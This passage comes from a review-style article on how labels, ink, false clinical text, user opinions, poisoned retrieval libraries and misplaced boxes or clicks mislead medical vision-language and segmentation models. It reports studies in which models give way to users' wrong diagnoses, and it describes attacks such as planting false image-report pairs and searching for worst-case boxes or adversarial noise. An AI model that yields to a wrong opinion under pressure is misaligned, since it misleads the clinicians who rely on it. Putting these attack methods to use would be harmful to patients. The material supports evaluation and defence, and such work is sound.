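Clusmann and colleagues checked for such labels on 3,795 slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that many developers use to train and test pathology models. On average, 11.6% had pen marks, ranging from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. Pen marks may be more common in routine practice, because slides may have been cleaned or cropped before they were added to a research collection.

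Five German pathology institutes then each checked at least 100 randomly chosen cases from the previous five years. On average, 18.1% of slides had marks, and 30.1% of cases included at least one marked slide. Of the marked slides, 66.6% had readable text and 44.7% had an outlined or highlighted region, so some had both. Multiplying the averages gives readable text on about 12% of all slides. The share of marked slides given in the preprint's discussion is around 25%, higher than in either survey.

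Much of this text would do little harm, such as the case numbers and institution names on the TCGA slides. But those slides also included tumour sizes, node counts and notes saying which tissue was cancerous. The surveys did not record how many labels stated a diagnosis. They also did not record how many labels were wrong, so nobody can calculate how many errors labels cause.

An accurate label can also mislead. Pathologists write notes on slides for follow-up molecular tests, so "BRAF" might mean that someone has requested the test, not that the mutation is present. A node count might refer to several slides when the model receives only one. A laboratory that scans slides before anyone reads them should produce fewer marked images than one that scans its archive or receives slides for a second opinion.

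### Ink and rulers in melanoma photographs

In an older dermatology study, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a convolutional network with a CE mark, which permits sale as a medical device in Europe. They used a dermatoscope (a magnifying skin camera) to photograph 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without marks in gentian violet, the usual surgical ink. They then cropped the marked photographs by hand to remove the ink.

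*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test of Moleanalyzer-pro, an approved network trained on more than 150,000 images. The test again used 107 moles and 23 melanomas, with scale bars from six sources digitally added to the photographs. Four of the six bars significantly reduced specificity.

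| Photographs | Melanomas flagged | Specificity | Moles wrongly flagged, of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, no ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| 2019, with ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| 2019, ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |
| 2021, no scale bar | 87.0% | 87.9% | 13 |
| 2021, the four harmful scale bars | 87.0% to 95.7% | 0% to 43.9% | 60 to 107 |

With the worst scale bar, the network flagged every mole as a melanoma and still missed at least one real melanoma. The bars were pasted in by computer, but *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) reports that Winkler's team had compared such bars with rulers photographed on the skin and found no significant difference.

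The direct harm from these errors is unnecessary biopsies and worry, since neither ink nor scale bars significantly increased the number of missed melanomas.

Ink almost halved specificity but lowered the AUROC only from 0.969 to 0.922, because the AUROC measures only how well the scores rank melanomas above moles. Ink raised the scores of both, so melanomas still tended to rank higher, but many moles now exceeded the fixed alarm threshold. Every photograph in that test set had ink on it. In a clinic where only some do, an inked mole could also outrank an unmarked melanoma. A hospital should therefore ask for specificity at the threshold the product uses, measured on marked and unmarked photographs of the same lesions.

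### How a model that cannot read learns from ink

Training adjusts a melanoma classifier's weights to reduce its errors on labelled images, but an image's label does not identify which pixels justify the diagnosis. If violet strokes appear more often beside melanomas than beside moles, a network can reduce its errors by treating them as evidence of melanoma, without understanding any writing. Researchers call this a learned shortcut. Winkler's team suggested that too many of the melanomas in the training images had ink on them, and heat maps of the pixels that most affected the score highlighted the markings.

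If ink and the lesion's appearance are independent once the diagnosis is known, the best prediction from the training data is

log-odds(melanoma | lesion, ink) = log-odds(melanoma | lesion) + log[ P(ink | melanoma) / P(ink | mole) ]

Suppose ink appears on 30% of melanoma photographs in the training set and on 5% of mole photographs. Ink then multiplies the odds of melanoma by six, so a lesion with a 10% probability of melanoma moves to 40%. In a clinic where doctors mark every lesion before removing it, ink is equally common on melanomas and moles, so it should not change the odds. The network will still multiply them by six because its weights are fixed after training.

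Such correlations arise from good clinical habits. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairness in skin diagnosis, notes that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers tend to appear alongside malignant lesions. In pathology, air bubbles and dust land at random, but pen marks are mostly near tissue that matters for the diagnosis, as *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images* (2024) points out.

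The area around a lesion can help a network predict the diagnosis. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained a network on skin images from which they had removed all information about the lesion. It still scored above a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance, so it must have used other regularities in the image collections. These may include ink and rulers, and *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) lists five more candidates, including hair, gel bubbles and dark corners.

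Software that prepares slides can prevent some of these shortcuts. In *Weakly supervised detection and classification of basal cell carcinoma using graph-transformer*, the program that cut slides into squares did not recognise pen marks as tissue, so the model never trained on them. In *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma*, however, incomplete cropping left pen marks in the training slides of one group. Marks drawn across the tissue are also harder to exclude than notes in the margin.

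A learned shortcut behaves differently from a label that a VLM reads, though the two can look like the same fault. A shortcut depends on a mark's appearance and pushes the answer in one direction, so the word "benign" written in violet ink would probably raise the melanoma score of the network tested in 2019. A VLM responds to what the label means, so "T1" produces a low tumour stage and "T4" a high one. A shortcut also requires a correlation in the training images, whereas the VLMs in the pathology experiment followed the logos of hospitals that do not exist.

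Photographing the same lesion with and without ink will reveal whether a classifier uses the ink as a shortcut. Tests of a VLM must include false labels, because true labels make the model look better than it is. A classifier built on an encoder that learned from captions needs both tests, because it could use the ink as a shortcut and also be misled by what a label says.

### How true labels inflate test scores

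If a share p of test images carries a true, readable answer, and the model copies those answers but achieves accuracy a on the rest, its overall score is

p + (1 − p)a

The score therefore exceeds the model's real accuracy by p(1 − a). A model that is right on half of unlabelled slides would score 56% on a collection where labels reveal the answer on 12% of slides. A model that is right on 90% would gain only about one percentage point. True labels inflate the scores of weak models most and make them look closer to good ones, and a vendor could report such a score in good faith.

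Marks also affect exam-style tests for VLMs. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited six collections of medical multiple-choice questions with images, 7,706 questions in all, and found 65 in which text inside the image gave away the answer or nearly did. They did not measure the effect on scores, but 65 questions could add less than one percentage point to the overall score. The problem is small for these collections but could be larger for a test set of routine pathology slides.

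Arrows, circles and similar annotations were far more common. When Wang and colleagues removed them from 200 images where they seemed to hint at the answer, accuracy fell by 3.2 to 3.75 percentage points for three of the models tested, including GPT-5.4-mini, and hardly changed for some others. A model could mention an arrow in its explanation without relying on it, so the explanations were a poor guide to which models relied on the annotations.

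Most of the inflation came from elsewhere. Thirteen open model configurations averaged 62.6% accuracy with the image, question and answer options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with the answer options alone. The researchers then selected or repaired 1,000 questions to form a harder set, on which accuracy was 26.6% with everything supplied and 5.2% without the image. The 5.2% is lower than guessing would normally give, probably because the selection favoured questions that models got wrong without the image.

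Training on pathology does not guarantee that a model uses the slide. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that SlideChat, the pathology VLM from the noise experiments, answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. Its base language model scored only 43.5% without the slide, so about 31 points of SlideChat's score apparently came from patterns it learned from its training questions. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), most of the whole-slide models tested gave identical answers under three conditions, and often repeated their diagnosis when a blank canvas replaced the tissue.

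These results give less reason to assume that specialised models would resist false labels, although neither paper tested labels. They also suggest that noise reduced SlideChat's overall accuracy so little partly because its answers hardly depend on the slide. A buyer should ask for a model's score with the images removed and its score on images without labels or annotations.

### Whether a model should trust a pathologist's label

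The models' trust in labels was arguably reasonable, because a note on a slide usually records what a pathologist has already concluded. Clusmann and colleagues accept that such notes are more often right than wrong. The three models averaged 52% on tumour stage when they had only the tissue, so if 95% of labels were correct, copying them would have made the models far more accurate. Even the invented logos were some evidence, because a slide from a prostate cancer centre would usually show prostate tissue. A test with a false label on every slide measures behaviour under conditions that no laboratory has.

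This defence is weaker for a model that can interpret the tissue. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads mutations from the tissue correctly 93% of the time and labels are right 95% of the time, the tissue reading is almost as reliable as the label. A model that weighed the two sensibly would sometimes follow the tissue when they disagreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did so successfully in the experiment, but the experiment used only 15 thyroid slides, so the result needs repeating.

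Copying also defeats the purpose of a second reader, which hospitals want mainly for cases where the first was wrong. If five of 100 slides have wrong labels, a model that copies the labels will repeat all five errors, and the pathologist may become more confident because the software appears to confirm the diagnosis. A model that is 93% accurate from tissue alone, with errors independent of the labels, would get four or five of those slides right but disagree with about seven correct labels. A model that is 52% accurate would disagree with about 46 correct labels, making it useless as a check. Copying therefore does more harm as models get better at interpreting tissue.

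The same problem applies to ink and rulers. If a doctor circles a worrying mole and then runs the software on the image, the score may be higher partly because of the circle. The result would then look independent while partly reflecting the doctor's own suspicion.

Whether a label is legitimate evidence depends on the task. Wang and colleagues argue that annotations may help in assisted work but invalidate a test of whether a model can find something by itself. A VLM that drafts a report from slides a pathologist has already read may reasonably use the pathologist's notes, provided the draft marks which statements come from them. Software used to check diagnoses should not receive those notes, because telling the tested models to ignore them did not work.

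## Judging the risk from text supplied beside the image

False statements can also reach a VLM as text, in the user's question, the reason for referral, an earlier report, a header field or a retrieved case. The software turns this text directly into tokens, so the words don't have to survive resizing and the image encoder doesn't have to read them. In the oncology and surgical experiments, text in the prompt caused serious harm, as did text in the picture. The risk is hard to judge because most text that accompanies a medical image is true, and the model needs it.

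### A normal X-ray with a report of pneumonia

Suppose a chest X-ray is normal, but the software attaches another patient's report, which describes pneumonia in the right lower lobe. The user asks whether the X-ray shows pneumonia. The correct answer is "no", but a model that always answers "no" would also get it right. A tester has to vary both the image and the report to find out how the model reached its answer.

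| Input | Model that reads only the image | Model that copies the report | Model that notices the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal X-ray, no report | No pneumonia | Unpredictable | No pneumonia |
| Normal X-ray, report of pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia in the right lower lobe | No pneumonia on this X-ray, but the report describes it: check the patient and date |
| X-ray with pneumonia, report calling it clear | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia, although the report calls the lungs clear |
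| X-ray with pneumonia, matching report | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, as reported |

All three models give the right answer in the last row, so they can't be distinguished using a test set in which every report is correct. Copied details are another clue, because if the model names the right lower lobe when nothing is visible there, it must have taken the location from the report or guessed. The output in the last column is the most useful to a hospital because it also alerts staff to a misfiled report.

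The right answer also depends on whose report it is and when it was written. If it is the same patient's report from three weeks ago, the pneumonia has probably cleared, and the report and the image don't conflict.

### False context on real chest X-rays

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) ran a large version of this test in *MC-CXR*, using 240 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a research collection of hospital X-rays and reports. For each case, a radiologist confirmed the true finding and chose a plausible false one. The researchers then rewrote the indication, the earlier report or a preliminary note to suggest the false finding, and left details such as location and severity unchanged. Ten VLMs had to choose one of 12 labels.

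False text made a model wrong on X-rays it had labelled correctly without any text in 45.6% of cases on average for the least harmful kind of text and 78.1% for the most harmful. Some of these changes may be due to instability, since true text also made some correct answers wrong. But 74.6% of the new wrong answers matched the false finding, whereas about 9% would have matched if they had been spread evenly over the other 11 labels. When the false context was visual, such as another patient's earlier X-ray, only 17.6% matched.

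The table gives accuracy over all 240 cases for five of the models.

| Model | X-ray alone | False indication | False earlier report | False preliminary note | True preliminary note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 27.9% | 15.4% | 10.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 10.4% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 20.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% | 66.2% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 31.7% | 17.9% | 13.3% | 12.1% | 64.6% |
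| NV-Reason-CXR 3B | 35.8% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 20.4% | 58.8% |

A false indication hardly lowered the commercial models' overall accuracy, while a false preliminary note cut it by almost half or more. An indication usually describes what the doctor suspects, whereas a preliminary note contains a conclusion that the model can copy. NV-Reason-CXR, which specialises in chest X-rays, was the most accurate model when given the false note but gained the least from the true one. MedGemma has broader medical training, yet the false note cut its accuracy by 62%.

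All of these models read the X-rays poorly, although guessing would score only 8%. They therefore had weak visual evidence to set against the text, and the rates of changed answers rest on few cases (about 51 for Claude Opus 4.7). The models also had to choose a label and could not report a conflict, so the experiment cannot show how often they would have noticed one. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) also used MIMIC-CXR and found that irrelevant reports strongly influenced answers, and that small changes in a prompt's wording could reverse a correct reading.

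### How strongly models favour text

Models also favour text outside medicine, though to very different degrees. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, asked ten VLMs questions about photographs, documents, maths problems and web pages. They supplied each question with supporting text, contradictory text or an unrelated passage, and warned the models that the text might be wrong. To measure the preference, they took the questions on which a model gave one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone, and calculated

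text preference ratio = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

where p_text is the share of these questions on which the model, given both, kept its text answer, and p_image the share on which it kept its image answer.

With contradictory text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on everyday photographs fell from 79% to 29%, and its ratio was 86%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 71%, with a ratio of 27%. Claude Sonnet's accuracy did not fall, and its ratio was 10%. Deng and colleagues call the general pattern "blind faith in text", which fits several of the open models but not the best commercial ones. On maths problems, however, GPT-4o's ratio rose to 49% and its accuracy fell from 59% to 41%. Models followed the text more when they were unsure of the image and sure of the text, as they often are with medical images.

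Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference arises because VLMs are built on language models trained on far more plain text than text paired with images. Their mathematical argument depends on simplifying assumptions. They also found that one model, Phi-3.5, relied more on the text when it came before the image, so the order of text and image in a product's prompt can matter. Telling a model to focus on the image instead of the text had little effect, lowering one model's average ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%.

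Medical VLMs may be easy to mislead partly because the image has little influence on their answers. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight openly available systems, two of which received no image. They kept each question the same and swapped in another patient's X-ray. When the finding they asked about was present on one X-ray and absent from the other, MedGemma 1.5 changed 53.5% of its correct answers. But it also changed 23.9% when the two X-rays had the same label, so the net effect of the finding was about 30 percentage points. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image.

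A text-only version of MedGemma, one of the two systems without images, scored 55.3%, which was higher than two of the five VLMs. The best VLM scored 68.8%. On a subset in which every finding was present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. An earlier version of the study, from June 2026, covered nine systems, including GPT-5, and put the text-only model within 5.7 points of the best VLM. In the revision by Lotfinia and colleagues, the gap is 14.1 points on the questions that both models answered, so the earlier figure should no longer be quoted. The audit measured use of the image, not resistance to false context, but a model that would give the same answer to almost any X-ray has little basis for rejecting a wrong report.

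Even text that contains no medical finding can change a diagnosis. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) asked 12 open VLMs to use written clinical data to distinguish people with depression from healthy volunteers. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. Mentioning MRI data in the prompt without supplying any raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's F1 from 0.153 to 0.728.

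The controls rule out the scan as the main cause. Falsely stating that another kind of brain scan was available gave a score of 0.702, while a sentence about the weather gave 0.056. When the researchers supplied an MRI picture, replacing it with an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a dog, largely preserved performance. Mentioning an MRI made the model more likely to diagnose depression in both patients and healthy volunteers. It barely changed larger models' scores, and it made several models worse on a second collection of patients. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B not to refer to MRI stopped it from doing so, but when the prompt mentioned an MRI, its F1 was still only 0.496, below the 0.52 expected from guessing.

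A header field or patient record entry could have a similar effect in a small model if the software copies it into the prompt. A check for contradictions between text and image would miss "Prior CT available" because the phrase is not a false diagnosis.

### Users who suggest the wrong diagnosis

A doctor who asks for a second opinion may mention the diagnosis they already have in mind. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs*, Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026) simulated this with 407 multiple-choice questions about medical images. They added a user's opinion and stated confidence, sometimes with a persuasive reason written by another model. The table shows accuracy when the opinion was wrong.

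| Model | No opinion | Wrong opinion | Wrong opinion with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.7% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Grok | 86.6% | 73.5% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.6% | 71.0% | 64.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 83.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 82.3% | 70.0% | 69.0% |

Accuracy fell more on harder tasks. MedGemma 4B's accuracy in grading lesions fell from 47% to zero. The more confident the user claimed to be, the more the opinion influenced this model, and opinions written in the style of a radiologist or teaching physician reduced accuracy the most. Step-by-step reasoning lowered MedGemma 4B's accuracy under a wrong opinion from 64.3% to 58.2%. Xue and colleagues report no clear benefit from larger models, but in their figures accuracy dropped about six points less for the larger versions of both Gemma 3 and MedGemma.

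They then trained MedGemma 4B with a method they call cross-modal reflection. Given each training question and its correct answer, GPT-4o wrote an explanation that interpreted the user's opinion, described the evidence in the image and resolved any disagreement between the two. MedGemma learned to produce such an explanation before answering. The training set balanced correct and wrong opinions so that the model would not learn to accept or reject all of them.

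On new images from the four collections used in training, accuracy when the user gave a wrong opinion and a reason for it rose from 45% to about 90%. Ordinary training on the correct answers, without user opinions, did just as well (91%). The two kinds of training gave different results on five collections that the model had not trained on.

| Five unfamiliar collections | No opinion | Wrong opinion with a reason | Loss |
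|---|---|---|---|
| Original MedGemma 4B | 72.1% | 52.0% | 20.1 points |
| Ordinary training | 64.3% | 44.1% | 20.3 points |
| Cross-modal reflection | 81.8% | 63.8% | 18.0 points |

Cross-modal reflection gave the best accuracy in both conditions, but a wrong opinion still lowered the model's accuracy almost as much as before. On unfamiliar images, the training mainly improved the model's general accuracy rather than its resistance to the user's wrong opinion. A hospital whose scanners or patients differ from the training data should therefore expect less protection than the 90% figure suggests. Clinicians had not checked the explanations GPT-4o wrote.

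Real users can also keep arguing, and tests with a single question cannot measure the effect of that pressure. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) gives examples of models that abandoned a correct reading when the user appealed to a superior's authority or a consensus among colleagues. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) applies ten rounds of objections, sometimes backed by a forged prescription that differs from the other version only in its "Diagnosis" field.

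### Poisoned reference cases

The experimental skin-cancer system adds similar past cases to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add entries to the library of past cases can attack such a system without access to the model or the patient's file. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents *MedThreatRAG*, an attack framework in which the attacker plants image and report pairs during routine updates. Some pairs contain false reports, some contain synthetic X-rays, and others pair an image with a report that subtly contradicts it.

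The table gives F1 for LLaVA-Med 1.5 on questions about a public chest X-ray dataset. The percentages in the first column are the study's poisoning levels.

| Library | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0 |
| Clean | 79.0 |
| Images and text poisoned, 15% | 59.3 |
| Images poisoned, 35% | 67.2 |
| Text poisoned, 35% | 53.7 |
| Images and text poisoned, 35% | 51.4 |

The largest drop, from 79.02 to 51.36, is the 27.66% reported in the paper's abstract. That figure is in percentage points, and the relative drop is 35%. Poisoned text did more harm than poisoned images, and at its worst it left the model worse off than with no library. Even the worst poisoning left Qwen-VL, the other model tested, with an F1 of 57.4, above its 53.6 without a library.

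Poisoning 15% or 35% of a hospital's archive would be a huge, conspicuous operation. Zuo and colleagues conclude that a single planted entry can steer answers, but their results tables include no poisoning rate below 15%. The claim is still plausible for a targeted attack. Retrieval selects the closest matches, and an entry made to resemble a particular patient's X-ray might be among them. A small library that many people can edit is at greater risk than a large archive of signed reports.

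### Honest errors, misleading users and outside attackers

The same false sentence can come from a clerk who opened the wrong record, a patient who wants a particular diagnosis, or an intruder. The motive affects how often this is likely to happen and what evidence is available, but not how well the model resists the false sentence, because it receives the same tokens in each case.

Honest errors will probably be the most common source of misleading text. Lee and colleagues list reports that are out of date, belong to another patient, summarise the record badly or began as a machine-written draft. If one in 500 attached reports were wrong, a hospital reading 100,000 X-rays a year would have 200 such cases. These reports contain no suspicious instructions, but checking patient numbers and dates will expose some of the errors.

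A misleading user knows the statement is false and may have one of the financial motives already described. They can rephrase the question until the model agrees, then keep only the favourable answer. This would be visible in a saved copy of the whole conversation but not in the final report alone.

An outside attacker has to change something that the system reads later, such as a stored report, a header field or a reference case. The attacker may never see the model's answer, but one change to a shared library can affect many patients. A record of who added each entry helps trace the change, unless the attacker used a stolen staff account.

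### When the model should follow the history

Radiologists routinely read the indication and earlier reports, and missing or inaccurate history can make their interpretation worse. Suppose a hazy patch is three times as common on X-rays of patients with pneumonia as on X-rays of patients without it. If one patient's chance of pneumonia was 10% before the scan, the patch raises it to 25%. If another patient's fever and cough had already raised the chance to 50%, the same patch raises it to 75%. A model that ignored the history would give both patients the same probability and be wrong about at least one of them.

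History should change how the model interprets the patch, but not whether it reports one. It can also supply facts the image cannot, such as when an operation took place or whether a shadow has grown since last year. In the pneumonia example, an earlier report is good evidence about the earlier X-ray but weak evidence about today's.

Training a model to distrust false text can also make it reject helpful text. Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples that included helpful, false and unrelated text. Its accuracy with false text rose from 29% to 71%, while its accuracy with helpful text fell from 92% to 88%. When they left out text-only examples, the model tended to reject text indiscriminately. A vendor that publishes only a model's resistance to false text could be selling one that rejects correct text too, so a buyer should also ask how much accuracy improves when the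 history is correct.

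## Judging the risk from arrows, boxes and clicks

An arrow that points at the wrong shadow contains no words, so a text filter will not find it. Such a mark may come from an attacker or from an earlier reader who was interested in a different finding.

### How a mark without words directs a model

A VLM or a contrastive encoder receives the mark as part of the image. A red circle around a lung nodule changes only the patches its line crosses, but the encoder can spread information about the circle to the patches inside it. If the question mentions "the red circle", attention can then give those patches more weight.

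The model learns what a circle means from its training images. The scientific figures in BiomedCLIP's training data often contain arrows and circles, with captions that refer to them. Authors usually mark abnormalities, so an encoder could learn to associate a circle with disease as well as with the place to look.

A promptable segmentation model such as SAM receives the position of a click, or the corners of a box, as coordinates separate from the image. SAM's image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, and a small separate network turns the coordinates into more vectors. A decoder combines the two and predicts which pixels belong to the object. The image file doesn't change, so a digital signature on it cannot reveal a false click.

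### Evidence that correct marks help

Denner and colleagues drew thin red arrows, boxes and circles on chest X-rays to mark the true location of each finding. The table gives BiomedCLIP's AUROC on four collections. For the marked images, the candidate captions also mentioned the mark.

| Image | PadChest-GR | VinDr-CXR | NIH14 | JSRT (lung nodules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.550 |
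| Arrow | 0.731 | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.541 |
| Box | 0.784 | 0.730 | 0.775 | 0.543 |
| Circle | 0.791 | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.568 |

Every kind of mark helped on the first three collections. On the fourth, BiomedCLIP classified nodules as malignant or benign, which is hard even for experienced radiologists. Only the circle gave a higher score than the unmarked image. With 154 X-rays, each of those scores has a standard error of about 0.05, so the circle's gain of 0.018 could easily be due to chance. The largest improvement in the study, 0.185, came from a similar encoder called BMCA-CLIP.

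Marks helped most with small findings. Thin lines worked better than thick ones, and colour made little difference. When the researchers moved the marks by up to 25% in random directions, performance declined gradually but stayed above the level for unmarked images.

Every X-ray in these tests contained at least one finding, and the marks started from its true location. A mark could therefore supply part of the answer. For example, a box with the size and position of the heart suggests an enlarged heart, whatever the pixels inside it show. The experiment does not separate this effect from the model using the image better, and it cannot show whether a circle around healthy lung would cause a false alarm.

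In *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM called MedVP-LLaVA to use marks drawn on images. A language model picks out the organ or disease mentioned in the question, and a detection model locates it. Software then draws a scribble, rectangle or ellipse there and adds an instruction to pay attention to that area. The table shows accuracy on three sets of questions with fixed answer options. For the last column, the researchers randomly removed four-fifths of the marks at test time.

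| Question set | Trained without marks | Trained with marks, all shown | Trained with marks, one-fifth shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 92.9% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| SLAKE | 87.2% | 92.9% | 89.5% |
| PMC-VQA | 54.1% | 58.3% | 57.9% |

Training with marks improved accuracy on all three sets. Without the marks, the model kept most of the improvement on VQA-RAD and PMC-VQA but lost more than half of it on SLAKE. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned during training where to look. Seeing test images in training may also have helped, because the paper's data table lists all 642 SLAKE images under both training and testing.

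A model that performs well without marks could still make errors when the marks are false, because a misplaced circle gives it wrong information rather than just leaving information out.

### Why false marks may mislead

A misplaced circle can have exactly the same pixels as a correct one. If a model gives a marked region more weight, or treats marking as a sign of disease, it will probably do so wherever the mark is. This is an inference from the experiments on correct marks. If it holds, the model should report false findings when someone marks healthy tissue, and miss lesions when a mark shifts weight to another region. The harm should be greatest for small or faint lesions, since correct marks made the most difference for those.

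Some examples from Zhu and colleagues support the inference. Their detection model sometimes put marks in the wrong place or marked images that contained nothing abnormal. In one illustrated case, the VLM reported an abnormality that wasn't there. In another, the correct answer was the left lobe, but the mark was on the right and the VLM answered "right lobe". The VLM could also count the marks on an image instead of the kidneys. These are single cases, reported without error rates or the VLM's answers to the same images unmarked, so the marks may not have caused every error.

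Wang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, but only with accurate marks. They audited exam-style questions and counted 4,970 drawn marks and overlays across 13,940 images. When GPT-5.4-mini's explanation relied on a mark, removing that mark turned a correct answer into a wrong one 14.3% of the time. Some of those answers would probably have changed on a repeated run anyway.

None of these three teams drew deliberately false marks and measured how often a medical VLM changed its diagnosis. Surgical ink misled a melanoma classifier, which shows that marks without words can do harm, but that classifier had learned a shortcut and was not following a pointer. An experiment is still needed that compares a VLM's answers to the same image with no mark, a correct mark and a false mark.

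### Measuring the overlap between outlines

For segmentation models, researchers have measured the effect of imperfect marks directly. They compare the model's outline with one that an expert drew. If A is the set of pixels inside the expert's outline and B the set inside the model's, the two usual measures are

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,  Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose a tumour covers 100 pixels and the model outlines 100 pixels, 80 of which are in the tumour. The two outlines together cover 120 pixels, so the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. Dice is 160/200, or 0.80. Both measures are 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the outlines do not overlap, but Dice is higher in between, so scores on the two scales are not comparable.

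Neither measure shows whether an outline is too small or too large. For a tumour that covers 100 pixels, an outline of 60 pixels, all inside the tumour, has an IoU of 0.60 and makes the tumour appear 40% smaller than it is. An outline of 167 pixels that includes the whole tumour has the same IoU but makes the tumour appear 67% larger. A doctor judging whether a treatment works would draw opposite conclusions from these two errors.

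### Boxes that people actually draw

Developers usually test segmentation models with a tight box, the smallest rectangle that contains the expert's outline. In *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) asked 2,500 crowd workers to draw boxes on 500 images from ten collections, three of them medical. For each image, a worker looked at it for three seconds, saw the target region for another three, and then drew one box from memory. The study produced 50 boxes per image, half drawn on phones and half on desktop computers.

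The researchers gave these boxes to various segmentation models. The table shows the average IoU as a percentage, followed by the standard deviation across people who drew a box around the same object.

| Model | Heart MRI | Breast ultrasound | Mixed medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, smallest version | 83 ± 10 | 61 ± 10 | 49 ± 13 |
| SAM 2.1, largest version | 79 ± 11 | 68 ± 10 | 54 ± 12 |
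| SAM-HQ 2 | 80 ± 10 | 69 ± 10 | 53 ± 12 |
| SAM-Med2D, a medical model | 74 ± 10 | 42 ± 11 | 40 ± 9 |
| MedSAM, a medical model | 40 ± 8 | 63 ± 8 | 49 ± 7 |

Two people who meant to select the same object could therefore get noticeably different outlines. Training on medical images reduced this variation only slightly in MedSAM and not consistently in SAM-Med2D. Tests with tight boxes also overstated how well the models performed in use. On the breast ultrasound images in the user study, the smallest SAM model scored 67% with tight boxes but about 61% with the workers' boxes.

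Asking staff to draw boxes more carefully may not solve the problem. On most of the collections, Moskalenko and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how closely a box matched the tightest possible box and the quality of the resulting outline. Moving one edge by one pixel could change the result sharply. Clinicians might draw more consistent boxes than crowd workers, but they would not have a correct outline to look at first.

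### Searching for the worst plausible box

The researchers first looked for the most damaging boxes by trying every size of box centred on an object. This took about a million runs of the model for one object, so they switched to a gradient method like the one used for pixel noise. They applied it to the four coordinates of the box and left the image and the model's weights unchanged.

An unrestricted search would simply move the box off the object. The researchers prevented this by using the 25,000 boxes from the user study to estimate how likely a person is to draw a box that differs from the tight one by a given amount. The search then looks for the box b that minimises

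Dice(b) − λ log p(b)

where Dice(b) is the overlap between the resulting outline and the correct one, p(b) is the estimated likelihood of the box, and λ is 0.1. A low overlap reduces the total, while an implausible box increases it. Reversing the sign of the Dice term finds the most favourable box instead. The search takes 50 steps, or less than two seconds per object on a data-centre graphics processor with the smallest SAM.

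The table gives the average IoU on 503 breast ultrasound images.

| Model | Tight box | Worst box found | Best box found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, smallest version | 78% | 56% | 81% |
| SAM, largest version | 75% | 59% | 79% |
| SAM 2.1, largest version | 80% | 49% | 83% |
| SAM-HQ 2 | 83% | 52% | 86% |

SAM-HQ 2 was the most accurate of these models with tight boxes, but the largest version of the original SAM was better with the worst boxes. A buyer who compares only the usual scores could choose the less reliable model. A small gap between best and worst scores does not show that a model is accurate. One version of RobustSAM had a gap of only 14 percentage points but scored just 29% with tight boxes.

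The worst boxes are not typical of what people draw. The likelihood estimate depends only on a box's overall difference from the tight one, so it treats equal errors on different sides as equally likely. The search also needs the model's weights.

An attacker who controls the viewing software could send such a box to the model, but replacing the finished outline would be simpler. The results therefore matter more as evidence that the model can be unreliable in ordinary use. A radiologist who sees a poor outline can redraw the box. In the experimental skin-cancer system, however, later steps depend on SAM's outline, so a badly placed click could affect the final diagnosis if nobody checks the outline.

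### Pixel noise that defeats every prompt

Redrawing the box does not help if the attacker has altered the image. Moskalenko and colleagues cite DarkSAM, an attack whose added noise makes SAM treat the whole picture as background, wherever the user clicks. They also cite a pattern that produces empty outlines on any image, with any prompt. They do not mention medical tests of either attack.

An empty outline is easy to notice when the user has just clicked on a visible tumour. It is more dangerous in software that measures tumours automatically and might record the empty outline as no disease.

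### Backdoors in learned prompts

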